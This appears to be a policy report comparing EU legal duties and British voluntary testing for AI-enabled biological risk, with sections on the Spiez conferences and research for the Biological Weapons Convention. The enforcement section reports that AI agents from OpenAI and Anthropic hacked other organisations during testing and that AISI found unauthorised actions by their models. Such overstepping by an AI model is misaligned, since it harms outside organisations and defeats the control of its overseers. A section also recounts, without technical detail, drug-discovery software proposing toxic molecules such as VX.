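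**Reporting.** Lakeside sends the AI Office a report on Heron by the release date, justifying this decision and describing what would make it invalid. The report includes the test results, any reports from outside testers, and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office thinks Lakeside is acting in good faith, Lakeside can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but must still send an interim version by the release date. The public may get a summary without the sensitive parts if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

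After releasing Heron, Lakeside monitors how people use it and gives independent researchers free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. If Heron is among its most capable products, Lakeside normally updates the report every six months. If Lakeside learns that Heron may have contributed to a death, it has ten days to tell the AI Office, or fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

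The weak point is Lakeside's figure of 1.5. Another company could choose 3, get the same test results, and release its model without extra safeguards. It would have to justify the number to the AI Office, which may object but has no figure in the Code to cite. The countries at the Seoul summit had the same difficulty with thresholds. There are good reasons for leaving the number out, since nobody knows what uplift on a harmless task implies about a real attack, but the omission lets two signatories follow the Code while accepting very different risks.

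Another problem is that the exemption for "similarly safe" models could let less capable models avoid outside testing. A company can compare a new model with one that was on the market before July 2025, even if the older one never went through this procedure. The exemption doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable, and the new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The exemption will therefore be of little use for the most advanced models of 2026.

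### Objections from companies

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The American government also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

Kaplan had a point about some details. Article 55 requires companies to test their models but doesn't mention outside testing, which is one of the Code's main requirements. The closest support in the Act is another recital, which mentions independent external testing "as appropriate". However, a company that dislikes the Code's method can comply with the Act another way, so the extra requirements bind only companies that accept them.

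The drafters responded to complaints about the burden mainly by simplifying the Code. They cut the number of commitments on systemic risk from 19 to 10 between the second draft and the final text, partly by merging some without removing their contents. Small companies can write shorter reports. The drafters also encouraged signatories to find more efficient methods if they can show that the results are at least as safe.

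Another worry about safeguards is that they will stop legitimate scientists from using AI. One example of the innovation Samwald and colleagues want is reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". They acknowledge that this takes more technical effort than blocking a subject.

### Objections about fundamental rights

The third draft upset many civil society groups and some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act, because the drafters had moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights out of the compulsory list. Critics of the Bletchley summit had similarly complained that it neglected present harms.

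The drafters kept the shorter list, but the final text requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this as a list that each company compiles from broad types of risk, with the four named risks needing particular attention. Examples include discrimination, privacy, and sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. The last two settle another question the first draft left open.

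The drafters also had a legal argument, based on the Act's definition of a systemic risk as one that is "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. A crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate, so discrimination fits this definition less well than help with advanced biology does. That reading is defensible, but the drafters did not apply it very consistently. Fairly simple models can also manipulate people, yet manipulation stayed on the compulsory list.

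The Code could have included both biosecurity and human rights, as the first draft did, though this would have meant more work for companies. CBRN would have been on the compulsory list even if discrimination had stayed on it.

### The gap for biological tools

Halstead thought AI-enabled biological tools would probably need a separate policy, and the Code does not provide one. It applies only to general-purpose models, and a program that designs proteins usually does only one kind of task. In guidelines published the same month as the Code, the Commission suggested that a general-purpose model would normally be able to generate language, images or video. A genome model that produces only DNA sequences would not meet that criterion, however dangerous it was. Most biological tools also need far less computing than the threshold.

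The drafters could not have extended the Code to biological tools, because their job was to explain how companies could meet Articles 53 and 55, which cover only general-purpose models. Covering biological tools would need new legislation, or a different law such as the proposed Biotech Act.

They did cover part of the danger. Companies must test a model with the kinds of tools it is likely to be used with, and must consider its access to other AI models as a source of risk. If Lakeside expects customers to connect Heron to protein-design software, it has to test the two together. The rule doesn't help when a scientist uses the software directly, or connects it to a chatbot whose maker didn't expect that use.

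A university group that publicly releases a dangerous design tool therefore has no duty under the Code, while Lakeside must study bioweapons before it can sell a holiday planner. This difference is partly justified because a chatbot may reach millions of people with no scientific training, but it is harder to justify for the 13 tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red, several of which are free to download.

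### Who signed and who refused

Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission had encouraged providers to sign by promising, in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), simpler compliance and enforcement focused on whether signatories followed the Code. By September 2026, the list of signatories in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was slightly shorter.

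| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code (21) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere; also Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, among others |

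The safety chapter matters only to companies whose models carry systemic risk, and many of the 22 signatories are small firms that have probably never trained one, so the total overstates how widely the CBRN provisions are used. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are among the few companies that matter most for biological risk. All four have accepted the procedure, including xAI, which rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright.

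The Chinese companies are the most important non-signatories. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are the two open-weight models that rebuilt biological tools in AISI's ReproBAIT test. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models once they are released, so assessing them beforehand matters more. A company that hasn't signed must still obey Article 55 if it puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but it has to show the AI Office that it complies in some other way. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

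Signatories can also influence how the Code works from now on. They belong to a task force under the AI Office that discusses guidance and technical developments and first met in January 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (2026). If its members agree on what "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" means for a chatbot, their interpretation could matter more than anything the biosecurity groups wrote in their consultation responses.

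## British voluntary testing and EU legal duties compared

Before a new AI model becomes widely available, Britain and the EU both want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Britain relies on companies to volunteer their models for testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI). The EU requires companies to assess their most powerful models themselves and report to the AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to punish companies that don't.

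### One worrying model in both systems

Suppose Lakeside, the invented company that made Heron, has trained a second chatbot called Osprey. Eight weeks before the planned release, its staff give 200 novices a harmless laboratory task. Twenty of the 100 with only the internet succeed, compared with 60 of the 100 who also have Osprey. Osprey has tripled the success rate, an increase far above Lakeside's own limit. Lakeside wants to sell Osprey in Britain and the EU. The model is over the EU's computing threshold, and Lakeside has signed the Code of Practice.

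| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | AISI may test Osprey if Lakeside agrees | Lakeside must reduce the risk and normally have outsiders test Osprey |
| When officials learn of the result | When Lakeside shares it, or when AISI's own tests find the problem | By the release date, in Lakeside's report |
| If Lakeside releases Osprey without fixing it | Ministers can object | The Commission can order changes, restrict or recall Osprey, and fine Lakeside |
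| If Lakeside won't cooperate | No penalty | A fine for ignoring questions or obstructing an evaluation |
| What the public sees | Whatever Lakeside and AISI choose to publish | A summary, if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk |

If Lakeside cooperates, British officials could have almost eight weeks' warning, while the AI Office might read about the result on the day Osprey goes on sale. If it doesn't, AISI has to wait and test the public version with all its safeguards switched on. Neither system requires Lakeside to get government approval before release.

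The AI Office might also hear about Osprey from someone else. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people with inside knowledge, such as Lakeside's engineers, and another for companies that build products on Lakeside's model. The general complaints form does not cover duties concerning general-purpose models, so a university biologist who gets alarming advice from Osprey has no form to fill in, though she could still write to Lakeside or the AI Office.

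### The Commission's powers and the maximum fine

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains how a case can escalate. The Commission starts with a formal request for information, which must set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

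Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model:

maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

If Lakeside has a turnover of €20 billion, its maximum fine is 3% of that, or €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The €15 million maximum applies to every company with a turnover below €500 million. It makes the law harsher on small companies in proportion to their size, but without it a start-up with a dangerous model and hardly any sales would risk only a very small fine.

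€600 million is about 11 days' revenue for Lakeside, but if a quarter of its sales were in the EU, a ban on all its products there would cost it €5 billion a year in sales. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than big fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

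Signing the Code doesn't protect a company from a fine, but the AI Office will take the company's commitments into account when setting the amount, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025).

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests asked about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, the part of the Act on which the Code's biological risk assessments are based.

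Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the EU AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

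These may be the same requests as in August, since Virkkunen's description closely matches the earlier one. However, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the office acted on advice from its scientific panel, which had met on 9 October. The Commission does not appear to have fined either company by early December.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Some argue that it covers only models on the market, and these models were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model got out and affected the European market. This seems narrower than the August report in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) that the Commission could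 evaluate models before release.

The dispute matters less for biological misuse than for hacking. An agent can attack a real company during a test, while Osprey's advice does no harm until someone outside Lakeside can use it. But under the official's interpretation, the Commission could not demand to examine Osprey during those eight weeks, when Lakeside could still fix it without disrupting customers.

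It is also unclear how well the Commission could test Osprey for biological risk. The requests reported so far were mostly about other things, though the Article 55 questions may have covered biology.

In September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment. By then AISI had been testing models for biological risk for more than two years. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and Article 92 lets the Commission bring in independent experts, so it doesn't have to employ its own virologists.

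Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the scientific panel, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). He used to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's CSER. Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the Code, is also a member. People who shaped British thinking on extreme risks therefore have a formal advisory role in the EU's enforcement, although the Commission makes the decisions.

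### Britain's missing AI law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models, as noted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Ministers first planned a short bill that would have made companies submit their models to AISI for testing. By June 2025 they had postponed it, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

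The bill did not appear. In March 2026, Computer Weekly's opinion article *The upcoming King's Speech* complained that there had been no bill and no consultation in 20 months. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that there was still no bill in September, after Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister.

The nearest thing to a commitment on biology came in July 2026, when Starmer's government said in its report on the Biological Security Strategy that, "as soon as parliamentary time allows", it would "scope options to legislate", including on dual-use risks from "AI-enabled biological capabilities". Scoping options means deciding what a law might contain, so the government did not promise to introduce one, and it gave no firm date.

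The wording is broader than the EU's rules because "biological capabilities" could include specialised tools as well as chatbots. But Burnham's government inherited the commitment and could drop it. The Straits Times reported that his ministers were also considering in August whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions with large collections of genome data.

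Members of Parliament have called for laws of their own, though mostly because of other dangers:

- The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI bill to deal with threats to human rights.
- Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that it would cover systems that can seriously damage national security by disabling or getting round human authorities. A chatbot that helped a terrorist in a laboratory probably wouldn't meet that definition. The bill lacks government support and is unlikely to become law.
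- Some members of the House of Lords proposed a "kill switch", which would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected this because Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", and people could still misuse a system elsewhere.

The government's objection is reasonable for biology, since an outbreak that starts abroad can reach Britain. But it applies to almost any national safety law, including the screening law ministers have been considering.

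Darren Jones, the minister who signed the foreword to the July report, had left the government by September. He then called for an international treaty on superintelligence, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported. He also wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. Its proposed principles include independent checks on developers and keeping the technology away from "bad actors". Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough. But in the government's account of his remarks, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he only asks companies to be transparent and offers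 them AISI's help, and he does not mention an AI bill.

### Access or enforcement

The best argument for the British approach is that it produced results early. By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release, two and a half years before the Commission could fine anyone. Companies may also be more open with a helpful partner than with an enforcer. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes the government's strategy as acting as an "honest broker" while the EU regulates more heavily.

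That argument weakened in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving AISI access, although it had let similar American organisations test the model. The model has relaxed safeguards, which makes an outside test especially valuable. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. IT Pro could not establish why Anthropic withheld access. Ruberry (2026) also reported the refusal in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

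Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report in which a senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. AISI still had some access, as it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release a few weeks earlier. But its access can depend on a US government decision, regardless of its scientists' expertise.

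EU law gives companies less choice than Britain's voluntary system. In the EU, companies with similar models have the same basic duties whether or not they sign the Code. In Britain, a careless company may avoid testing that a more careful rival accepts despite the risk of embarrassing results.

However, a report does not provide access to the model. The EU system relies heavily on tests that Lakeside runs or arranges, measured against limits Lakeside chose. The Commission can order its own evaluation, but that takes time and skilled staff, and Lakeside might challenge it legally. Enforcement also works only if the company wants European customers.

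AISI has a different problem with independence, because it needs the companies' goodwill. Anthropic is contributing to the government's AI Biosecurity Lab, and Matt Clifford, formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser, is Anthropic's head of international affairs. There is no evidence that either tie has softened AISI's findings, and in August it reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But a company can respond to such criticism by withholding its next model from AISI, whether or not Anthropic did so.

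The short bill that ministers postponed in 2025 would have dealt with much of this. Requiring companies to give AISI access before they sell a model in Britain would keep AISI's expertise and treat companies more equally. In June 2026, even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing. But if the White House objected, an American company would have to defy its own government or delay its British release. Some might delay, and British customers would then get new models later.

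Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the Commission could also use it. The Commission can demand access but has less experience of biological testing, so AISI's scientists could be very useful as outside evaluators. Companies would then know that AISI might evaluate their models for the Commission even if they avoided its voluntary tests in Britain.

### Small tools and open models

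Neither system deals well with specialised biological tools, which the EU's rules on general-purpose models leave out. AISI can study such tools, as it did in the ReproBAIT test, but developers don't have to tell AISI about them.

Another gap concerns open models. Latham & Watkins explain that the EU exempts open-source general-purpose models from many duties unless they carry systemic risk. If Lakeside trained a smaller version of Osprey with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold, and let anyone download it, the Act would not presume that the model carried systemic risk, so Lakeside would not have to assess whether it helped novices with biology. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk, but only after someone noticed the problem.

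By then, recalling the model would do little good, and someone could have retrained a copy to remove its safeguards. Anyone who makes a large enough change may become a provider under EU law, with duties for that change, but the Commission can't easily fine an anonymous user.

AISI can normally test an open model only after its release, which is also too late. Useful checks on these models have to happen before anyone can download them, or at a later stage such as DNA synthesis. A legal duty based on what a model can do in biology, whatever its size, would cover more of these models than the EU's threshold does. Britain's July 2026 commitment is vague enough to allow such a law, but the government would still have to decide who does the testing and what result should stop a release.

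## Spiez Laboratory's Convergence conferences

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds its Convergence conference roughly every two years. Scientists and arms control officials meet there to discuss research that could affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The best-known warning about misuse of the specialised AI that drug companies use to look for new medicines came out of one of these conferences. The EU's rules on general-purpose models mostly don't cover such software.

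### How the conferences work

Switzerland started the Spiez CONVERGENCE series in 2014. The name refers to the growing overlap between chemistry and biology. Chemists now make DNA, for example, and factories use enzymes from living things to produce chemicals. The overlap matters to diplomats because separate treaties cover chemical and biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent body.

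Spiez Laboratory and the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich run the series, with support from the Swiss foreign and defence ministries. According to Spiez Laboratory's *NBC arms control*, the laboratory's arms control staff also work on Swiss interests in disarmament and export control negotiations, so they know which issues diplomats dispute.

*Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden et al., 2022) explains how the two institutions choose what to discuss. They look for research that could affect the treaties, then invite speakers from universities, start-ups and multinational companies. (In Cambridge's horizon scans, the participants propose the subjects.) Government officials who work on chemical and biological weapons also attend. All speakers have to consider what harm their research could do, and many start doing so before they arrive.

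Suppose three people, each of whom knows something the other two don't, are discussing a start-up's robot that mixes perfumes for customers who order online. The start-up's founder explains how the robot works. Someone from a large chemical company points out that it breaks down with thicker liquids, and an official asks whether an inspector could find out who had ordered what.

In 2016, three of the four session chairs came from outside Spiez Laboratory, including John Walker of the British Foreign Office. *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016*, by Schmidt and Mogl, states that the laboratory is responsible for the conference report and that the report is not an official Swiss position. Governments therefore don't have to negotiate its wording, but none, including Switzerland's, has to agree with it.

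### AI at successive conferences

Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* lists reports on the first five conferences, each 41 to 48 pages long. The organisers' summaries and articles show how AI became more prominent.

| Conference | AI in the organisers' accounts |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | No separate topic; a general heading of "enabling technologies" |
| September 2016 | No separate topic, though big data was on the programme |
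| September 2018 | A way to make sense of big data, predict chemical reactions and suggest new structures; "reliable safeguards" needed |
| September 2021 | A talk on drug-discovery software that had suggested possible nerve agents |
| September 2022 | Mature enough to influence a wide range of sciences |

*Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018* (Mogl and Schmidt, 2018) reported that discussions had moved since 2014 from materials and equipment to information, automation and remote manufacturing. This shift is a problem for arms control, which has relied heavily on monitoring physical goods, because scientists can email designs without sending anything through customs. Mogl and Schmidt presented their summary to diplomats at the CWC's review conference in November 2018, so governments had heard, more than three years before the subject made headlines, that AI in chemistry needed safeguards.

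In 2016 the organisers also warned against hype and asked for proportionate policies. They judged that gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, probably had modest relevance to weapons.

3D printing is a good example of why the conferences return to old subjects. Officials had worried that people would use it to make specialised equipment that export controls stop them from obtaining. Participants at the 2018 conference heard that only industrial printers, run by skilled staff, could make parts of the necessary quality. Four years later, Brackmann and colleagues wrote that the technology still had not developed as people had feared. Officials have limited time, so it is useful for them to know which concerns are less urgent.

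The sixth conference took place in September 2024, on dates Spiez Laboratory (2024) announced that June. A seventh would normally follow in 2026. *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026), a Spiez Laboratory web page from March, describes the purpose of the series but gives no date for another meeting. It is unclear whether a seventh conference has taken place or produced a report.

### The drug-discovery experiment

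The organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to talk at the 2021 conference about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its scientists had spent decades using computers to improve human health and had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but by their own account the idea of misuse "had never struck us".

The company's software suggests new molecules that might work as medicines. As an exercise for the talk, the team tested whether it could suggest poisons instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's scoring threshold. They included VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents, and other known chemical weapons, although none of these had been in the training data. Many of the rest were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than the known weapons.

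Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company then wrote *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) with Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, who contributed in a personal capacity. The paper described the result as a wake-up call for their field.

Ekins recalls in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that *Science* rejected the paper. *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted it after several rounds of comments and asked the team to remove many of the details. The journal then published it early by mistake, and the team found out only when blogs picked it up. Ekins thought the paper got more attention because it came out during a war started by a country known for using chemical weapons. Some people emailed to ask for the molecules, and the company refused.

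Urbina and colleagues proposed mostly modest remedies:

- a code of conduct for companies, which would train their staff and secure their technology
- controlled access to published models, so that developers can see who uses them
- a hotline for reporting anyone who is designing toxic molecules for a harmful purpose
- more ethics teaching at universities, especially for computing students
- discussion of misuse at the big scientific conferences

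They also promised to restrict access to any models their own company made public.

### Predictions and weapons

The team generated all 40,000 molecules on a computer and didn't make or test any of them. It also didn't check whether anyone could make the new ones. Ekins called the work "incredibly preliminary".

The widely quoted number of toxic molecules depends on the threshold the team chose for predicted toxicity, and a stricter threshold could have produced a far smaller number. The team made none of the molecules, and some might be impossible to make. The predictions deserve extra caution because many of the molecules were unlike the substances the toxicity model had learned from, and such models are usually least reliable on unfamiliar examples.

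The rediscovery of VX is better evidence, because VX is already known to be deadly. Ekins regarded it as validation and a reason to stop. It showed that the software could identify a real weapon, though VX is not a new danger, since chemists discovered it in the twentieth century. The result was also good publicity for the company, because it showed that its product worked. The paper declares that Urbina and Ekins worked there.

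Critics responded quickly. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough such weapons. M. M. Blum made a similar point in *No chemical killer AI (yet)*, a reply in the same journal. As Brackmann and colleagues summarise it, anyone who wanted a chemical weapon would find it easier to use a known one than to develop a new one. They add that a newly designed poison would still count as a chemical weapon if someone used it as one, so AI does not create a loophole in the ban itself.

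Blum's objection is convincing when applied to terrorists, who have little reason to take on a research project when older weapons would do, but less so for a government with its own chemists and plenty of time. The CWC bans every toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, but its inspection system is built around lists of chemicals. The lists include whole families as well as single substances, so they may already cover a new chemical related to VX, but a poison with a very different structure could fall outside them.

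Urbina and colleagues acknowledged that making a harmful substance still takes some expertise in chemistry or toxicology. But they wrote that their work showed that an autonomous, non-human creator of a deadly chemical weapon was "entirely feasible", which a list of untested predictions can't show. They responded to the debate in July 2022 with a short letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use*.

### From the paper into policy

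Other people's accounts of the result became more exaggerated over time. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) was fairly careful, and described a thought experiment that became a "computational proof". By August, *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (2022), a podcast by Patja, Sewell and colleagues from the American legal publication Lawfare, said in its introduction that the model could design "thousands of new biochemical weapons in a matter of hours". The introduction treated designs for molecules as weapons and stated their predicted toxicity as fact.

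A drug-design program reportedly alarmed British officials before the Bletchley Park summit, and it was almost certainly the one in this study. In the United States, the government's cybersecurity agency invited Ekins to speak about it at a seminar in July 2024 (slides in Ekins 2024, *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*). Officials were paying attention, but these cases don't show that they changed a rule because of the paper.

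The OPCW has the most reason to act on the paper. In June 2022, only three months after the paper came out, the OPCW's scientific advisers and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry held a two-day workshop on AI-assisted chemistry at OPCW headquarters (Gubala, Saha and colleagues, 2023). International workshops take a while to arrange, so the advisers may well have been interested already. That September, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, opened the Spiez conference in person.

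The OPCW has since held a series of meetings on AI, according to *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*. The largest was a global conference for AI experts, policymakers and diplomats, which Morocco hosted in Rabat in October 2024. The OPCW's paper for the event, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Advancing the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024), is more optimistic than Urbina and colleagues' paper. It opens by describing how AI is making chemistry cheaper, faster and more effective, and how this could benefit the OPCW's own work.

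The OPCW's scientific advisers also have a working group on AI. The CWC provides for a permanent Scientific Advisory Board, so an official body can consider findings from a meeting like Spiez. The board can only advise, and the treaty's 193 members decide whether to act.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no such board. In February 2024, a network of science academies tested a possible model for one, using AI as the trial topic. IAP (2024) lists Invernizzi among the vice-chairs.

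### Early notice without a duty to act

Spiez can claim a specific effect more convincingly than most of the advisers who worked on Britain's Biological Security Strategy. The company's scientists say they had never considered misuse until Spiez invited them to the conference, and that they ran the experiment for it. Someone else might have tried the same thing later, but this study would not exist without Spiez. That effect was on scientists, however, and there is much weaker evidence that the conferences have changed what governments do.

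Governments don't have to respond to what their officials hear at the conferences. A concerned official has to persuade a minister, who then has to persuade other countries. Both treaties provide for reviews of scientific developments, but members don't have to act on them. The organisers called for safeguards on AI in 2018, and four years later Urbina and colleagues wrote that their own commercial tools, along with open-source software and many public datasets, were available with no oversight.

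Giving the conference formal powers might make it less useful, because a company is probably more willing to discuss how its product could cause harm when nobody in the room can regulate it. It would make more sense to keep the meeting informal and require a treaty body to publish a response to each report, even if the response is that nothing needs to change.

Asking researchers to imagine how their work could hurt someone also carries a risk. The invitation from Spiez led Urbina and colleagues to generate thousands of possible poisons that they would otherwise never have thought of, and then to publicise that this could be done. They admitted that they had "crossed a grey moral boundary", and that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. Lewis and colleagues at Oxford had advised researchers to think about such hazards before starting an experiment.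 However, Urbina's team withheld the sensitive details, and since the data and software were already widely available, a capable attacker probably learned little.

The benefit of the warning depends on whether other companies took notice. Urbina and colleagues asked how many of the hundreds of firms using AI for drug discovery had considered misuse, but they had no answer. A survey of what those firms have changed since 2022 would be better evidence of the warning's value than how often officials have cited it.

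## Research for the Biological Weapons Convention: UNIDIR, SIPRI and VERTIC

The Spiez conferences can alert officials to a new danger, but only the 189 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) can decide how to address it under the treaty. Three European institutes do research for them. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva, develops policy options for negotiators. SIPRI, near Stockholm, studies how arms control rules apply to new technology, and VERTIC in London helps countries put treaties into national law. The members have been negotiating since 2022 over a permanent source of scientific advice, which could cover AI. They had not agreed on one by early December 2026.

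### What the treaty requires and lacks

The BWC has no list of banned agents. Whether an agent is legal depends on its type, quantity and intended use.

| Article | What members agreed | Possible bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| I | Never to develop, make, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them | Covers a harmful agent even if AI designed it |
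| III | Not to transfer these to anyone, or help any state or international organisation to get them | Could cover supplying a model to another country's weapons programme |
| IV | To enforce the ban at home | Lets each country decide whether its laws should mention AI |
| V and VI | To consult each other about problems; a member can complain to the UN Security Council | Would apply to a suspected AI-assisted programme too |
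| X | To share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes | Gives poorer countries an argument for access to AI tools |

A UN Security Council resolution of 2004, number 1540, adds a duty to keep biological weapons from terrorists and other groups outside government.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, but this may achieve little if the accused country or one of its allies has a veto.

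In place of inspections, members are supposed to send in a form each year about their laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine factories, biodefence work and laws. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley of SIPRI report in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) that from 2020 to mid-2025, 60 members sent the form every year, 76 in some years and 53 never. Thirty-five had not sent one since the system began in 1987. The missing forms seem to be due mainly to staff shortages and turnover, and less to political resistance.

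Members formally review the treaty only about every five years. AI models can change a great deal in that time, and no standing panel of scientists advises members between reviews.

### UNIDIR's options for negotiators

UNIDIR published a study of possible ways to review science for the BWC in June 2021, eighteen months before members agreed to negotiate over a review mechanism. IAP, the network of science academies that tested a model advisory body in 2024, cited the study in its report. Participants in that test discussed how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation, but did not try to write recommendations. The test therefore showed that such a group could have a useful discussion, but not whether it could agree on advice.

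UNIDIR also works on verification, or checking whether members are keeping to the treaty. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024), James Revill, who heads UNIDIR's work on weapons of mass destruction, wrote that investigators now have methods that may not have existed during the earlier talks, such as tracing a germ to its source and searching public data. He also warned of a gap between what is technically possible and what member states think about it.

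UNIDIR's recent work on AI consists largely of briefings for diplomats, which it runs with the treaty's small support staff. It held one on AI design tools in November 2025 (UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges*) and another on the most advanced general-purpose models on 5 February 2026, four days before a negotiating session (UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*).

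In August, UNIDIR brought scientific advisers to Geneva to explain how similar bodies work. They advised that a panel should record disagreements openly and that diplomats need short, plain briefs (UNIDIR, 2026). AI is only part of UNIDIR's work on biological weapons. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argued that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and to military equipment and supplies.

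UNIDIR has access to key people in the negotiations. Their chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, explained his draft text at a UNIDIR webinar in 2025, according to CBW Events (2025). But a delegate's attendance at a briefing doesn't show that the briefing changed the delegate's position.

### SIPRI's work on controls

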